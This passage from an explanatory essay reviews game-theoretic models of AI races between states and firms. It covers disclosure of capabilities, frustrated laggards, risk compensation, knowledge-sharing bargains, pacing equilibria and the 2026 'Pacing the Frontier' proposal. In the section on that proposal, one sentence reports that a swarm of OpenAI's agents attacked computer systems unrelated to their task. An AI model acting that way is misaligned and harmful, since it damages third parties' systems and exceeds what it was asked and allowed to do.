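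This version is more realistic for AI if several developers will run dangerous systems, regardless of who builds one first. It also suggests that a country can reduce the risk only so far by being careful on its own, because its rival may respond to the extra safety by taking fewer precautions.

### If a disaster costs more

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let states differ in how bad they would find a disaster. They prove that the race never becomes less safe when states would, on average, find a disaster worse, whatever the states know about each other.

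Under the Oxford payoffs, enmity is relative to the fear of disaster, so it halves if both states come to see a disaster as twice as bad compared with winning safely. In the race with *µ* = 1.44, an enmity of 0.9 and no luck, halving the enmity cuts the risk of disaster from about 49.5 per cent to 34 per cent with private information and to 28 per cent with public information. Disclosure therefore makes the race safer at the lower enmity, although it made no difference at 0.9.

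In this model, a campaign that convinced both governments that AI could be catastrophic would therefore reduce the risk, and it could also make openness about capabilities safer. The calculation leaves out any effect the campaign might have on how much the governments think winning is worth. It also assumes the message reaches both sides. When capabilities are public and luck plays no part, the risk depends on the second-placed state's enmity and not the leader's, so persuading only the leader would change nothing.

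Emery-Xu and colleagues apply the result to types of government. They suggest that democracies may be more averse to disasters than autocracies, since democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. In their model, a democracy is less careful when it faces an autocracy than when it faces another democracy, because it responds to its rival's lower standards. But how governments treat casualties in war is only indirect evidence of how they would treat AI risks, because they may not know how likely an AI disaster is or whom it would hurt.

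### Disclosure, evaluations and intelligence

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness about capabilities helps when a technology is new and luck matters a great deal, but can be harmful near the end of a race or in a mature field. By their criteria, the AI race probably became more decisive, meaning less dependent on luck, as developers moved from searching for a workable approach to improving one they already had. That would strengthen the case for hostile rivals keeping their capabilities private, although anyone applying the rule would have to estimate decisiveness (*m*), which nobody can measure directly.

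Governments are already publishing estimates of the gap between rivals' AI capabilities. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. The gap was about two months on the tests DeepSeek chose. CAISI also used non-public tests, and DeepSeek's model did worse on some of them.

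In a race model, those two estimates could lead to very different behaviour. But a lead in months doesn't convert directly into a capability gap, and race models compare that gap with what a rival could gain by cutting safety. An eight-month lead is secure if the rival would save only two months by dropping all precautions, but not if it would save a year.

The estimates also change over time. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as finding that recent open models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. News like this makes rivals less careful if they believe it. Public estimates can also be uncertain. In a preliminary evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, CAISI based its estimate of overall cyber ability on a single set of 41 tasks, so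 it reported a wider margin of error. Real disclosure therefore falls between the private and public cases. It also tends to miss systems that companies have built but not released, a lag that *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes in its model.

Evaluations can also affect how decisive people think the race is. A government that sees a chart of steady improvement may conclude that more investment will reliably bring more capability, whoever is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can add to the risk. Their example was the excitement over large language models in 2023, when they could still cite experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. That example is now badly out of date, but the mechanism doesn't depend on it.

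None of this is a good argument against testing AI systems for danger. In the model, states already know exactly how much risk each safety level carries, so a test can reveal only who is ahead. A real evaluation may also reveal a hazard that the developer didn't know about, and evaluators could share that finding without publishing a ranking. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that companies can disclose what their competitors already know with little or no competitive harm. Such disclosures would not change what the players in a race model know about each other.

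Good intelligence about a rival is most valuable when it corrects an exaggerated fear. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous missile race in the 1950s by credibly revealing its true capabilities. They don't model when a state would choose to do this, because they take what states know as given. A state that expects to be far ahead has a reason to reveal its capabilities, since it could then take more safety precautions, while one that expects a close race has a reason to stay quiet. Rivals might then read silence as evidence that the race is close.

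Knowing what a rival is doing can have a different effect from knowing how capable it is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that advance at the same speed and choose when to stop for good. If each immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where it would stop if its rival stood still. A firm can safely stop there because it knows its rival will see this and stop too. If firms are slow enough to detect a stop, there are also equilibria in which both race forever and disaster is certain.

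Faster detection doesn't always help, however. Suppose each firm trusts the other to some degree but suspects it might never stop. A modest improvement in detection can then make it attractive to wait for proof that the rival has stopped, which eliminates the equilibrium where both stop early. That equilibrium returns only when detection becomes faster still. Under an agreement to pause, inspectors would therefore need to confirm quickly that each side had stopped, which they could do without revealing which side was ahead.

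## Whether a large lead is safer than a close race

In the Oxford model with public information, a wider gap between the top two teams makes the winner more careful until it reaches full safety. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a gap can instead be far more dangerous than a tie. In their model, states learn about the technology over time, and a state that is behind can deploy what it has instead of waiting to catch up. The paper is a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

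### Waiting or deploying early

Two states race to deploy a new technology, and the first to succeed gains a decisive military or political advantage. Each state's knowledge of the technology is at level 1, 2 or 3, and both states can see both levels. At the end of each period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance, *α*, of moving up a level.

In every period, each state either waits or deploys the technology. A state at level 1 has only one version to deploy and understands it poorly. A state at level 2 can deploy the strongest version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology, so its deployment always works and never causes a disaster. The race therefore ends safely once any state reaches level 3.

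Two versions may differ only in how people operate them. For example, President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. This made it more likely that they could stop an invasion, but also that a subordinate's mistake would start a nuclear war.

Below level 3, a deployment can win the race, cause a disaster or change nothing. Four probabilities describe this:

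- *δ*₀ is the chance of disaster when a state deploys the strongest version it can build.
- *δ*₁ is the lower chance of disaster when it deploys a version one level weaker.
- *σ*₁ is the chance that deploying a level-1 version changes nothing, so 1 − *σ*₁ is the chance that it ends the race, whether in victory or disaster.
- *σ*₂ is the chance that deploying a level-2 version changes nothing, and is lower than *σ*₁.

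If both states deploy in the same period, the stronger version takes effect first, and a coin toss decides between equal versions.

Each state receives 0 if it wins, −*e* if it loses, and −1 if there is a disaster. These are the Oxford payoffs minus 1, so *e* still represents enmity. *e* is always below 1 here, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster. When the model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report the least dangerous one. Their results therefore describe rivals who coordinate as well as they can without a binding agreement, and real rivals might do worse.

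### When the laggard gambles

Stafford and colleagues compare a gap, where the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, with a tie at level 2. Their Proposition 2 shows that the safer of the two depends on the product *e*(1 − *σ*₁), which is enmity multiplied by the chance that the laggard's inferior technology would end the race:

- If *e*(1 − *σ*₁) is at most 2*δ*₁, neither a gap nor a tie carries any risk.
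- If it is above 2*δ*₁ but no higher than a second threshold, *τ*, a tie is riskier than a gap.
- If it is above *τ*, a gap is riskier than a tie.

The lower threshold follows from the choice facing two tied states. If both wait for level 3, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects to lose *e*/2. A state that deployed the weaker version now would end the race with probability 1 − *σ*₁, which would reduce its expected loss by (1 − *σ*₁)*e*/2 but create a disaster risk of *δ*₁. When *δ*₁ is at least (1 − *σ*₁)*e*/2, both states wait until one of them has mastered the technology.

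Above that threshold, tied states both deploy the weaker version. When there is a gap, the laggard still waits, because the only version it can build carries the higher risk, *δ*₀. The leader either waits too or deploys its weaker version. A gap is then safer because at most one state takes risks.

Above *τ*, the laggard stops waiting and deploys its inferior technology. If it expects to lose anyway, it loses about *e* by waiting. Deploying ends the race with probability 1 − *σ*₁, so it is worthwhile when *e*(1 − *σ*₁) is greater than roughly *δ*₀. The exact value of *τ* depends on the other parameters. The proof also requires *δ*₁ to be low, *δ*₀ to be intermediate, and learning to be either slow enough or fast enough, although the paper's numerical calculations suggest that the pattern holds more widely.

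One of the paper's examples sets *δ*₀ at 0.11, *δ*₁ at 0.01, *σ*₂ at 0.75 and *α* at 0.01. If 1 − *σ*₁ is 0.14, the model gives these risks:

| Enmity | *e*(1 − *σ*₁) | Disaster risk with a gap | Disaster risk with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 0.021 | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.070 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.126 | 41% | 6.8% |

In the third row, the gap gives almost no advantage, because a leader with this much enmity deploys its weaker version instead of waiting. The difference is large in the last row, where the laggard gambles. Each time it deploys, it has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster and only a 3 per cent chance of winning. It accepts these odds because a disaster is only slightly worse for it than the defeat it expects. If it caught up, it could achieve the same performance with a 1 per cent risk of disaster and would have a fair chance of winning.

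Stafford and colleagues call such a state a frustrated laggard. It will not gamble if its enmity toward its rival is low or its technology is very weak, no matter how strong the other factor is. They compare it to a runner near the end of a race. Runners who are level don't need to cheat, and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind may see cutting a corner as the only way to win.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers some support, but its result about laggards is exploratory and came after the preregistered hypotheses had failed.

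In a race among three states, having one leader and two laggards is safest when enmity is low or inferior technology is ineffective. A three-way tie is safest when enmity is high and inferior technology is effective. Between these extremes, two leaders and one laggard can be safest, so it is hard to judge the danger from the number of competitors without knowing their positions.

### Why the leader may hurry

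A laggard that is about to gamble also changes what the leader should do. Suppose the strongest version either state can build carries a 16 per cent risk of disaster, and the leader's weaker version carries 5 per cent. If the laggard waits, the leader can cut that period's risk from 16 to 5 per cent by choosing the weaker version.

If the laggard is also deploying, using the weaker version cuts the risk only from about 17 to 16 per cent, because the laggard may well cause the disaster instead. With the values from another of the paper's examples (*σ*₁ = 0.5 and *σ*₂ = 0.05), using the weaker version also lowers the leader's chance of winning in that period from 79 to 34 per cent. At an enmity of 0.3, a leader that would use the weaker version against a patient laggard switches to the strongest version against a gambling one.

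The leader takes risks partly because it fears losing, and partly because it wants to end the race before the laggard can cause a disaster. The second motive applies even to a leader that cares a great deal about safety. Stafford and colleagues compare it to preventive war, where a state attacks early because it expects to be in more danger later.

In another version of the model, a disaster harms mainly the state that causes it. The leader then has no reason to pre-empt its rival's accident, but both states still take risks to win. The results about gaps and ties still hold in this version, according to the paper.

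### Why the basic model gives a different answer

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that is well behind can neither win nor cause a disaster, so the leader's safety level, *gap*/*e*, can rise with its lead. In Stafford and colleagues' model, being ahead doesn't stop a rival from deploying. The laggard can try in one period, achieve nothing, and try again in the next. Because attempts can be repeated, an 11 per cent risk per attempt contributes to a total risk of 41 per cent.

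Luck alone doesn't produce this result. In the basic race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, the weaker state sometimes wins too, but a leader that is further ahead can still lower the total risk by being more careful. The leader's care doesn't make a frustrated laggard's own deployments safer.

Stafford and colleagues call their assumptions about how the race ends crucial. They suggest that a race would work differently if it ended when one side fell far enough behind to give up, and they would expect the most corner-cutting when the laggard was close to dropping out.

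Which model suits AI better depends on what it takes to win. A state might gain a lasting advantage by using an inferior cyberweapon or drone swarm before its rival uses a better one, in which case there is a real concern that a frustrated laggard will gamble by deploying early. If the advantage requires a system above a high threshold of ability, a laggard can't win by deploying what it already has, so it would have less reason to gamble and a large lead would be safer.

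Even if the model is right, it is hard to apply to policy. When a frustrated laggard is about to gamble, outsiders could reduce the risk either by helping it catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. These policies are opposites, and a small mistake about the laggard's position could make either one harmful. For example, slowing a rival that is level with the leader might turn it into a frustrated laggard, and so might helping a hopeless one. Stafford and colleagues caution against focusing mainly on changing the size of the gap. They see more promise in reducing enmity, which never increases the risk in their model.

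### How safer technology can increase the risk

Risk compensation means taking more risks because an activity has become safer. In this model, an improvement in the strongest version of the technology can lead states to deploy that version when they would otherwise have waited or used a weaker one. If enough states do this, the total risk of disaster rises.

The paper's low-enmity example sets *e* at 0.3 and starts with one state ahead. A state at level 2 can deploy its weaker version with a 5 per cent risk of disaster, and each state has a 25 per cent chance of learning in each period. Only *δ*₀, the risk from the strongest version a state can build, varies.

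When *δ*₀ is above about 20 per cent, tied states would use only the weaker version. The leader therefore has little to fear from the other state catching up, and both states wait while one is ahead. The total disaster risk is about 4 per cent.

When *δ*₀ falls just below 20 per cent, tied states switch to the strongest version. This makes a tie worse for the leader, so it deploys its weaker version at once, hoping to win before the laggard catches up. The total risk jumps to about 10 per cent, even though the leader's weaker version is just as dangerous as before.

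When *δ*₀ falls below about 17 per cent, the laggard starts to deploy as well, and the leader responds with its strongest version. Total risk jumps again, to about 18 per cent, then declines as the technology improves further.

The results are quite different if the states are more hostile. The table adds the same race with an enmity of 0.6:

| Disaster risk from the strongest version (*δ*₀) | Total risk when *e* = 0.3 | Total risk when *e* = 0.6 |
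|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 19% | 10% | 20% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 6% | 6% | 6% |

The more hostile states already deploy their strongest versions at every risk level in the table, so they can't respond to an improvement by becoming bolder, and each improvement makes them safer. The less hostile states start out much safer, but they can respond by becoming less cautious. Their total risk never returns to 4 per cent, even if *δ*₀ falls almost to the 5 per cent risk of the weaker version.

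The sudden jumps come partly from giving states only a few versions to choose from. With a finer range of choices, behaviour would probably change more gradually, and an improvement might lose some of its benefit without increasing the total risk. The basic mechanism doesn't depend on this model, though, since *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also finds that low risk sustains racing while high risk rules it out.

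Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, seems to contradict this, concluding that greater danger does not deter a race at all. Tan considers a race already under way, in which the winner takes almost everything and a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally, whoever caused it. A player deciding when to deploy faces the same potential catastrophe whether it or its rival goes first. The harm from a catastrophe therefore cancels out, and the decision depends only on the prize.

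The cancellation holds only if the rival's deployment is just as dangerous as one's own and holding back offers no protection. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state can reach a safer level of knowledge by waiting, and its rival may be waiting too. Their example of the hurried leader is close to Tan's case, because once the laggard was deploying anyway, caution could reduce the risk in that period by only about 1 percentage point. Danger deters a state mainly when it believes that its rival will also hold back.

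Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers who work on the safety of military technology could sometimes wait to share their results until the safety improvement is large enough to outweigh any extra risks states take because of it. Researchers could also concentrate on making a weaker version of a technology safe, so that states choose it over a more powerful one. The paper's main example is fully autonomous weapons, which major militaries had held back from deploying for fear of terrible mistakes. A modest safety improvement might persuade them to deploy these weapons while serious risks remained.

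This warning applies only when fear of accidents keeps developers from deploying a system. If they would deploy it anyway, making it safer reduces the total risk.

### Sharing knowledge to keep a rival out of the race

A leader can also try to persuade the laggard to leave the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, another preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which the leader offers the laggard knowledge in exchange for leaving. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't using it to build weapons.

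In this model, two states do research on AI. Every discovery brings some immediate benefit and might be the breakthrough that wins the race. Research costs money and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states.

Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The leader benefits because it is certain to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research. Both also face fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

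Whether both states accept a deal depends on the size of the gap. In one of the paper's examples, a laggard that is one discovery behind refuses because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. At a gap of two discoveries, both accept. At three or more, the leader refuses because the laggard is too small a threat to justify a deal. If discoveries short of the breakthrough are less valuable, any sufficiently large gap prevents a race, since a distant laggard either accepts a deal or gives up on its own. If those discoveries are valuable enough, there is no gap at which both states accept.

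Surprisingly, higher stakes can make the leader more willing to share. In the example, the state that loses the race suffers a penalty of 4 in every later period. If that penalty were only 1, the leader would refuse to share at any gap, because it would have too little to fear from losing.

A deal in which the leader pays the laggard cash to stop its research can unravel. The laggard falls further behind while it isn't doing research, until the leader no longer needs to pay. A laggard that foresees this will leave the deal before that point, so the leader will stop paying earlier still, and in the end neither side agrees to start. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because the laggard stays close enough to resume the race. Under other conditions, cash works and sharing doesn't.

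Stafford and Trager also find that the bargain can hold when one side can't see whether the other is complying. A laggard might do research in secret, but it would have to pay for that research and risk an accident that revealed it. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share knowledge on a fixed schedule instead.

Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to other states. Countries without the bomb, including some that could have built one, wanted something in return, and the 1968 treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. Today only nine states have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could develop them.

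The treaty's success is weaker evidence for the bargain than these numbers suggest, because many states without the bomb were also protected by a nuclear-armed ally. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that the political scientist Dane Swango rejects their reading of the treaty because he argues that the United States was not committed to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons. They also cite studies finding that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, although one of those studies also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

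An AI bargain would also require more of the laggard. The nuclear powers already had the bomb when they negotiated the treaty, whereas a state that gave up AI research would help its rival win a race that was still undecided. The laggard enforces the bargain by threatening to resume the race, and that threat no longer works once the leader has made the breakthrough.

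## When rivals slow down without being forced to

A leader can keep a laggard out of the race by sharing knowledge with it. Rivals may also slow down without such sharing if each fears a disaster enough and can see what the other is doing. The Oxford model can't show this because its teams choose a safety level once and never respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when two AI firms that care only about profit would hold back without a government forcing them to.

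### A race with adjustable speeds

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A firm that pauses keeps the capability it already has. Meanwhile, safety work advances at a steady speed *g*, also between 0 and 1. This raises a threshold, the highest capability that is safe.

There is no risk while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can strike at any moment and would end both firms' profits for good. The hazard, the rate at which disasters occur, may rise as that firm gets further above the threshold. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing systems remain unsafe until safety work catches up. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed *g*.

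At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of *α* a year, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of *β*. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at *α* − *β*. If both pace, they grow at *g*(*α* − *β*). Pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together when the hazard from racing is no smaller than the growth that each firm gives up:

*hazard* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

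If *g* is 0.5 and *α* − *β* is 0.10, the hazard must be at least 5 per cent a year. When the hazard rises during the race, the condition applies to the effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.

This condition compares two joint outcomes. What each firm will do also depends on a second number, (1 − *g*)*α*. Suppose *α* is 0.30 and *β* is 0.20, which makes the second number 15 per cent. For strategies that depend only on the current state of the race, Fudenberg and Koh find three regions:

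- Below 5 per cent, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- From 5 to 15 per cent, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 15 per cent, pacing is an equilibrium, and a strategy of always racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the same as the joint condition because no rival can move faster than full speed. A firm that races from the threshold therefore gets at least the joint racing payoff whatever its rival does, so it won't pace if pacing would give it less than that.

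The upper cutoff comes from the case where the leader's rival always races. If the leader slows down, the rival's progress still cuts into the leader's profits, so the leader gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α* instead of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Between the two cutoffs, the firms face the same trust problem as in a stag hunt. Both would rather pace, but neither wants to pace against a rival that always races.

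The table continues the example with a constant hazard and a 15 per cent discount rate, so firms value profits less the later they arrive. Values are multiples of a firm's current annual profit, and pacing from the threshold is always worth 10. The last column shows how long two firms that are level would pause to let safety work catch up.

| Hazard per year | Value of racing | Equilibria | Longest pause |
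|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 11.1 | Racing | None |
| 6% | 9.1 | Both | 0.9 years |
| 8% | 7.7 | Both | 2.3 years |
| 10% | 6.7 | Both | 3.2 years |
| 16% | 4.8 | Pacing | 4.8 years |

Firms that are already too far above the threshold keep racing, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth and facing too much danger in the meantime. Restraint is therefore easier to start early.

The first row shows how much risk profit-seeking firms might accept. They race at a hazard of 4 per cent a year, even though that adds up to a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years. They count only the loss of their own future profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

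In the paper's equilibrium, pacing requires the leader to give up its lead. The leader slows down or pauses, sometimes after racing a little further, while the firm behind races until it catches up. The two then pace together. The leader accepts this only because it expects the other firm to pace later. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slowed down for a rival that would race regardless would earn about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start.

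Firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any breach. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat works whenever pacing is worth at least as much as racing. But cooperation isn't always safe. With the numbers in the table's three middle rows, firms can also take turns developing beyond the threshold in equilibrium, and both earn more than they would by pacing.

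Faster safety work makes restraint easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example fall from 5 and 15 per cent to 2 and 6 per cent, because pacing firms don't have to slow down as much. But research that only lowers the hazard of exceeding the threshold makes racing more attractive, an effect similar to the risk compensation in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

The model assumes that both firms know exactly where the threshold is, which no AI developer knows today. It also assumes that safety work advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. If a pause slowed safety work too, capability would take longer to become safe.

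### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

AI companies use new systems internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, *L*, between developing a capability and deploying it. The capability brings profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only at deployment.

A firm that has agreed to pace can then race in secret for a time *L*, gaining a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. When its rival finds out and starts racing too, the lead remains, and the cheating firm earns higher profits until disaster strikes. The longer *L* is, the more a firm gains from cheating.

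In the example above, pacing is possible with a lag of up to about 1 year when the hazard is 6 per cent, 3.1 years when it is 8 per cent and 5.8 years when it is 10 per cent. Above 15 per cent, pacing is possible with any lag. These limits would be shorter if profits, discounting and danger all ran faster. At ten times the speed, the 3.1-year limit would fall to less than four months.

Both firms racing remains an equilibrium outcome at every lag, however high the hazard. If two firms are level and one will race anyway, the other prevents nothing by slowing down.

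This reverses the usual result in the static models, where knowing a rival's capability often makes hostile players less careful. In those models, a player can use the information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Here a player can also respond to cheating, and the prospect of a quick response deters it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance by letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

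### When stopping is permanent

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin*, a July 2026 paper by Fudenberg and Koh, opens with this exchange.

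In that paper's model, a firm that stops developing new technology stops for good. The danger comes from development, so it ends when both firms have stopped. A firm wants to continue as long as its own progress raises its profits at a faster rate than the hazard.

Competition leads firms to stop later because it makes progress more profitable. In one example, a firm whose rival never got started would stop after 1.9 units of development, while two competitors who can immediately see when the other stops could continue to 3.5, when the hazard would be almost twice as high.

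Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm might be facing a rival that will never stop. They measure trust by the odds that the rival is rational and find three cases when news of a stop arrives with a delay:

- With low trust, neither firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- With medium trust, there is one equilibrium in which rational firms stop at once and another in which they never do.
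- With high trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile. If the odds are twice the level at which this case begins, the chance that two rational firms both race forever is at most a quarter.

In the paper's example, both firms stopping at once can be an equilibrium even if a firm sees only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. The chance can be this low because racing in the example is extremely dangerous. A race lasts one period on average before disaster, and stopping together is worth 8.5 times as much as racing forever.

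At this level of trust, better monitoring can do harm. Both firms stopping at once is no longer an equilibrium when the average delay in detecting a stop falls below about 2.3 periods, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first and letting the other firm follow becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56 periods. In the September paper, better monitoring doesn't do this harm, partly because a firm that slows down can speed up again if its rival doesn't follow.

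In another variation of the model, the danger a technology creates remains even after development stops, so firms respond to how much the next step would add to it. Suppose a step would raise a firm's profits by 8 per cent and add 1 percentage point to the annual risk of disaster. A firm that discounts the future at 5 per cent would refuse the step if the existing risk were 5 per cent a year, but would take it if the risk were 15 per cent, because it would have less expected future profit to lose. Warnings that disaster is already likely could therefore weaken restraint, unless they also persuade firms that stopping would make them safer.

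### Two models of states with opposite conclusions

Roussel and colleagues argue that self-interest could lead two states to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, a state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, and −*C* if there is a disaster. Luck matters more when the parameter *σ* is higher. A state's safety level is *s* if it races and 1 if it pauses.

Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let *B* be (1 − *s*)/*σ*. A state will pause alongside a rival that pauses if

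*C* ≥ *W*(1 − exp(−*B*))*q*/(1 − *s*) − 1

and it will pause even if its rival races if

*C* ≥ *sW*(exp(*B*) − 1)*q*/(1 − *s*) − 1

Setting *s* at 0.85, as they do, gives these results for two equally capable states:

| Prize (*W*) | Luck (*σ*) | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

For values between the two numbers in each row, either outcome is possible, and the states need to trust each other. In the first row, a state that pauses while its rival races reduces the risk of disaster only from 15 to 12 per cent, and its own chance of winning falls from 50 to 18 per cent.

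A fourth result is possible when one state is ahead. Suppose *W* is 1, *σ* is 0.1 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. When *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses while the laggard races and has a 38 per cent chance of winning. When *C* is above 3.6, both pause. In this example, a clear lead therefore makes a moratorium easier, provided both states fear disaster enough.

Roussel and colleagues stress that their model, unlike the Oxford model, lets the cost of disaster exceed the value of winning. But enmity already measures how bad defeat is relative to disaster, so a high *C* is equivalent to low enmity, where enmity equals *W*/(1 + *C*). In the first row, mutual pausing becomes possible when enmity falls to about 0.39 and certain only when it falls to about 0.10.

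More importantly, if both states pause in the model, one of them still wins the full prize, with no risk and no loss from the delay. These payoffs fit a temporary halt for safety work better than a lasting ban on superintelligence. A state that wanted the technology soon, or doubted that anyone could ever make it safe, would find a moratorium less attractive than the model implies.

Tan concludes that states will race even when they expect to lose by it. Each compares deploying AGI first with letting its rival do so. Let *V* be the value of AGI, *π* the chance that it is safe, *D* the loss that each side suffers in a disaster, *I* the cost of deployment and *S* the second state's share of the value. A state prefers to go first when *V* is above

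*I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*)

but it expects to gain from deploying only when *V* is above

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*)

Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. If *π* is 0.8, *I* is 1, *D* is 10 and the winner takes everything, it runs from 1.25 to 3.75. If *D* rises to 50, it runs from 1.25 to 13.75. A worse disaster makes more races ruinous without stopping any of them. (Tan's formula for the width of the region subtracts the two values in the wrong order, but the conclusion stands.)

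The two models disagree mainly because Tan assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. The size of the prize doesn't explain the disagreement, since both models can assume that the winner takes everything. Suppose *V* is 3 and *D* is 10. A state that deploys first expects −0.6, one that lets its rival go first expects −2, and if neither deploys, both get 0. A state therefore does better by going first if its rival is about to deploy, and by waiting if its rival will wait. Once the possibility that neither deploys is included, Tan's game becomes a stag hunt too.

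The other difference is that holding back makes the outcome safer in the moratorium model but not in Tan's. But this effect is small when the states are level, so most of the disagreement is about what each side expects of the other. Tan's assumption fits a state with strong evidence that its rival is about to deploy. It is harder to defend years earlier, when both sides can still change their plans.

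Firms fall into a similar trap in the model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, where too many race even though each expects to be worse off. Fudenberg and Koh group it with the Oxford model as a game in which firms decide once and for all, so no firm can slow down first and see whether the others follow.

Sharing the prize would weaken the pressure in Tan's model, as the Windfall Clause does in the Oxford model. In the example with *D* at 10, the suicide region disappears if the second state gets 40 per cent of the value. Tan also proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage, though no court could enforce this after an existential disaster.

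Fear of disaster can even speed up a developer that thinks it is safer than its rival. Suppose it puts its own chance of safe deployment at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7. If *D* is 10, going first spares it an expected loss of 1, which equals the cost of deployment. It would then prefer to go first if AGI had any value to it. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium, and it grows with *D*. A campaign that convinces such a developer of the danger, without changing its opinion of its rival, could make it hurry.

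### The proposal to pace the frontier

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies released *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They wrote that competitive pressure keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. By mid-September, 1,386 people had signed.

That month, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the whole industry to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that even an extra year or two would now be valuable.

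Under the plan, AI companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

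The first step closely matches the remedy for hidden progress in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. But if only Anthropic has evaluators, its rivals can check on it while it can't check on them. The evaluators would also have to tell rivals quickly if a company exceeded the agreed pace, which is a different job from checking its safety practices.

Two days after the essay appeared, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of other large AI companies had backed the call. Such statements are easy to make, but they could matter if the hazard is in the middle region, where firms need to believe their rivals will slow down. If the hazard is in the lowest region, firms would race regardless of what their leaders had said.

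Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead. That is hard to reconcile with the model's pacing equilibrium, in which the leader lets its rival catch up before they pace together. An agreement that preserved the leader's position would suit the leader better, but it would give everyone else less reason to sign.

Critics have pointed to that conflict of interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms and their profits. The model partly supports the objection to self-regulation, since firms that count only their own losses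 will race despite hazards that the public might find intolerable. The model doesn't include a government, so it can't show whether one would choose a better pace.

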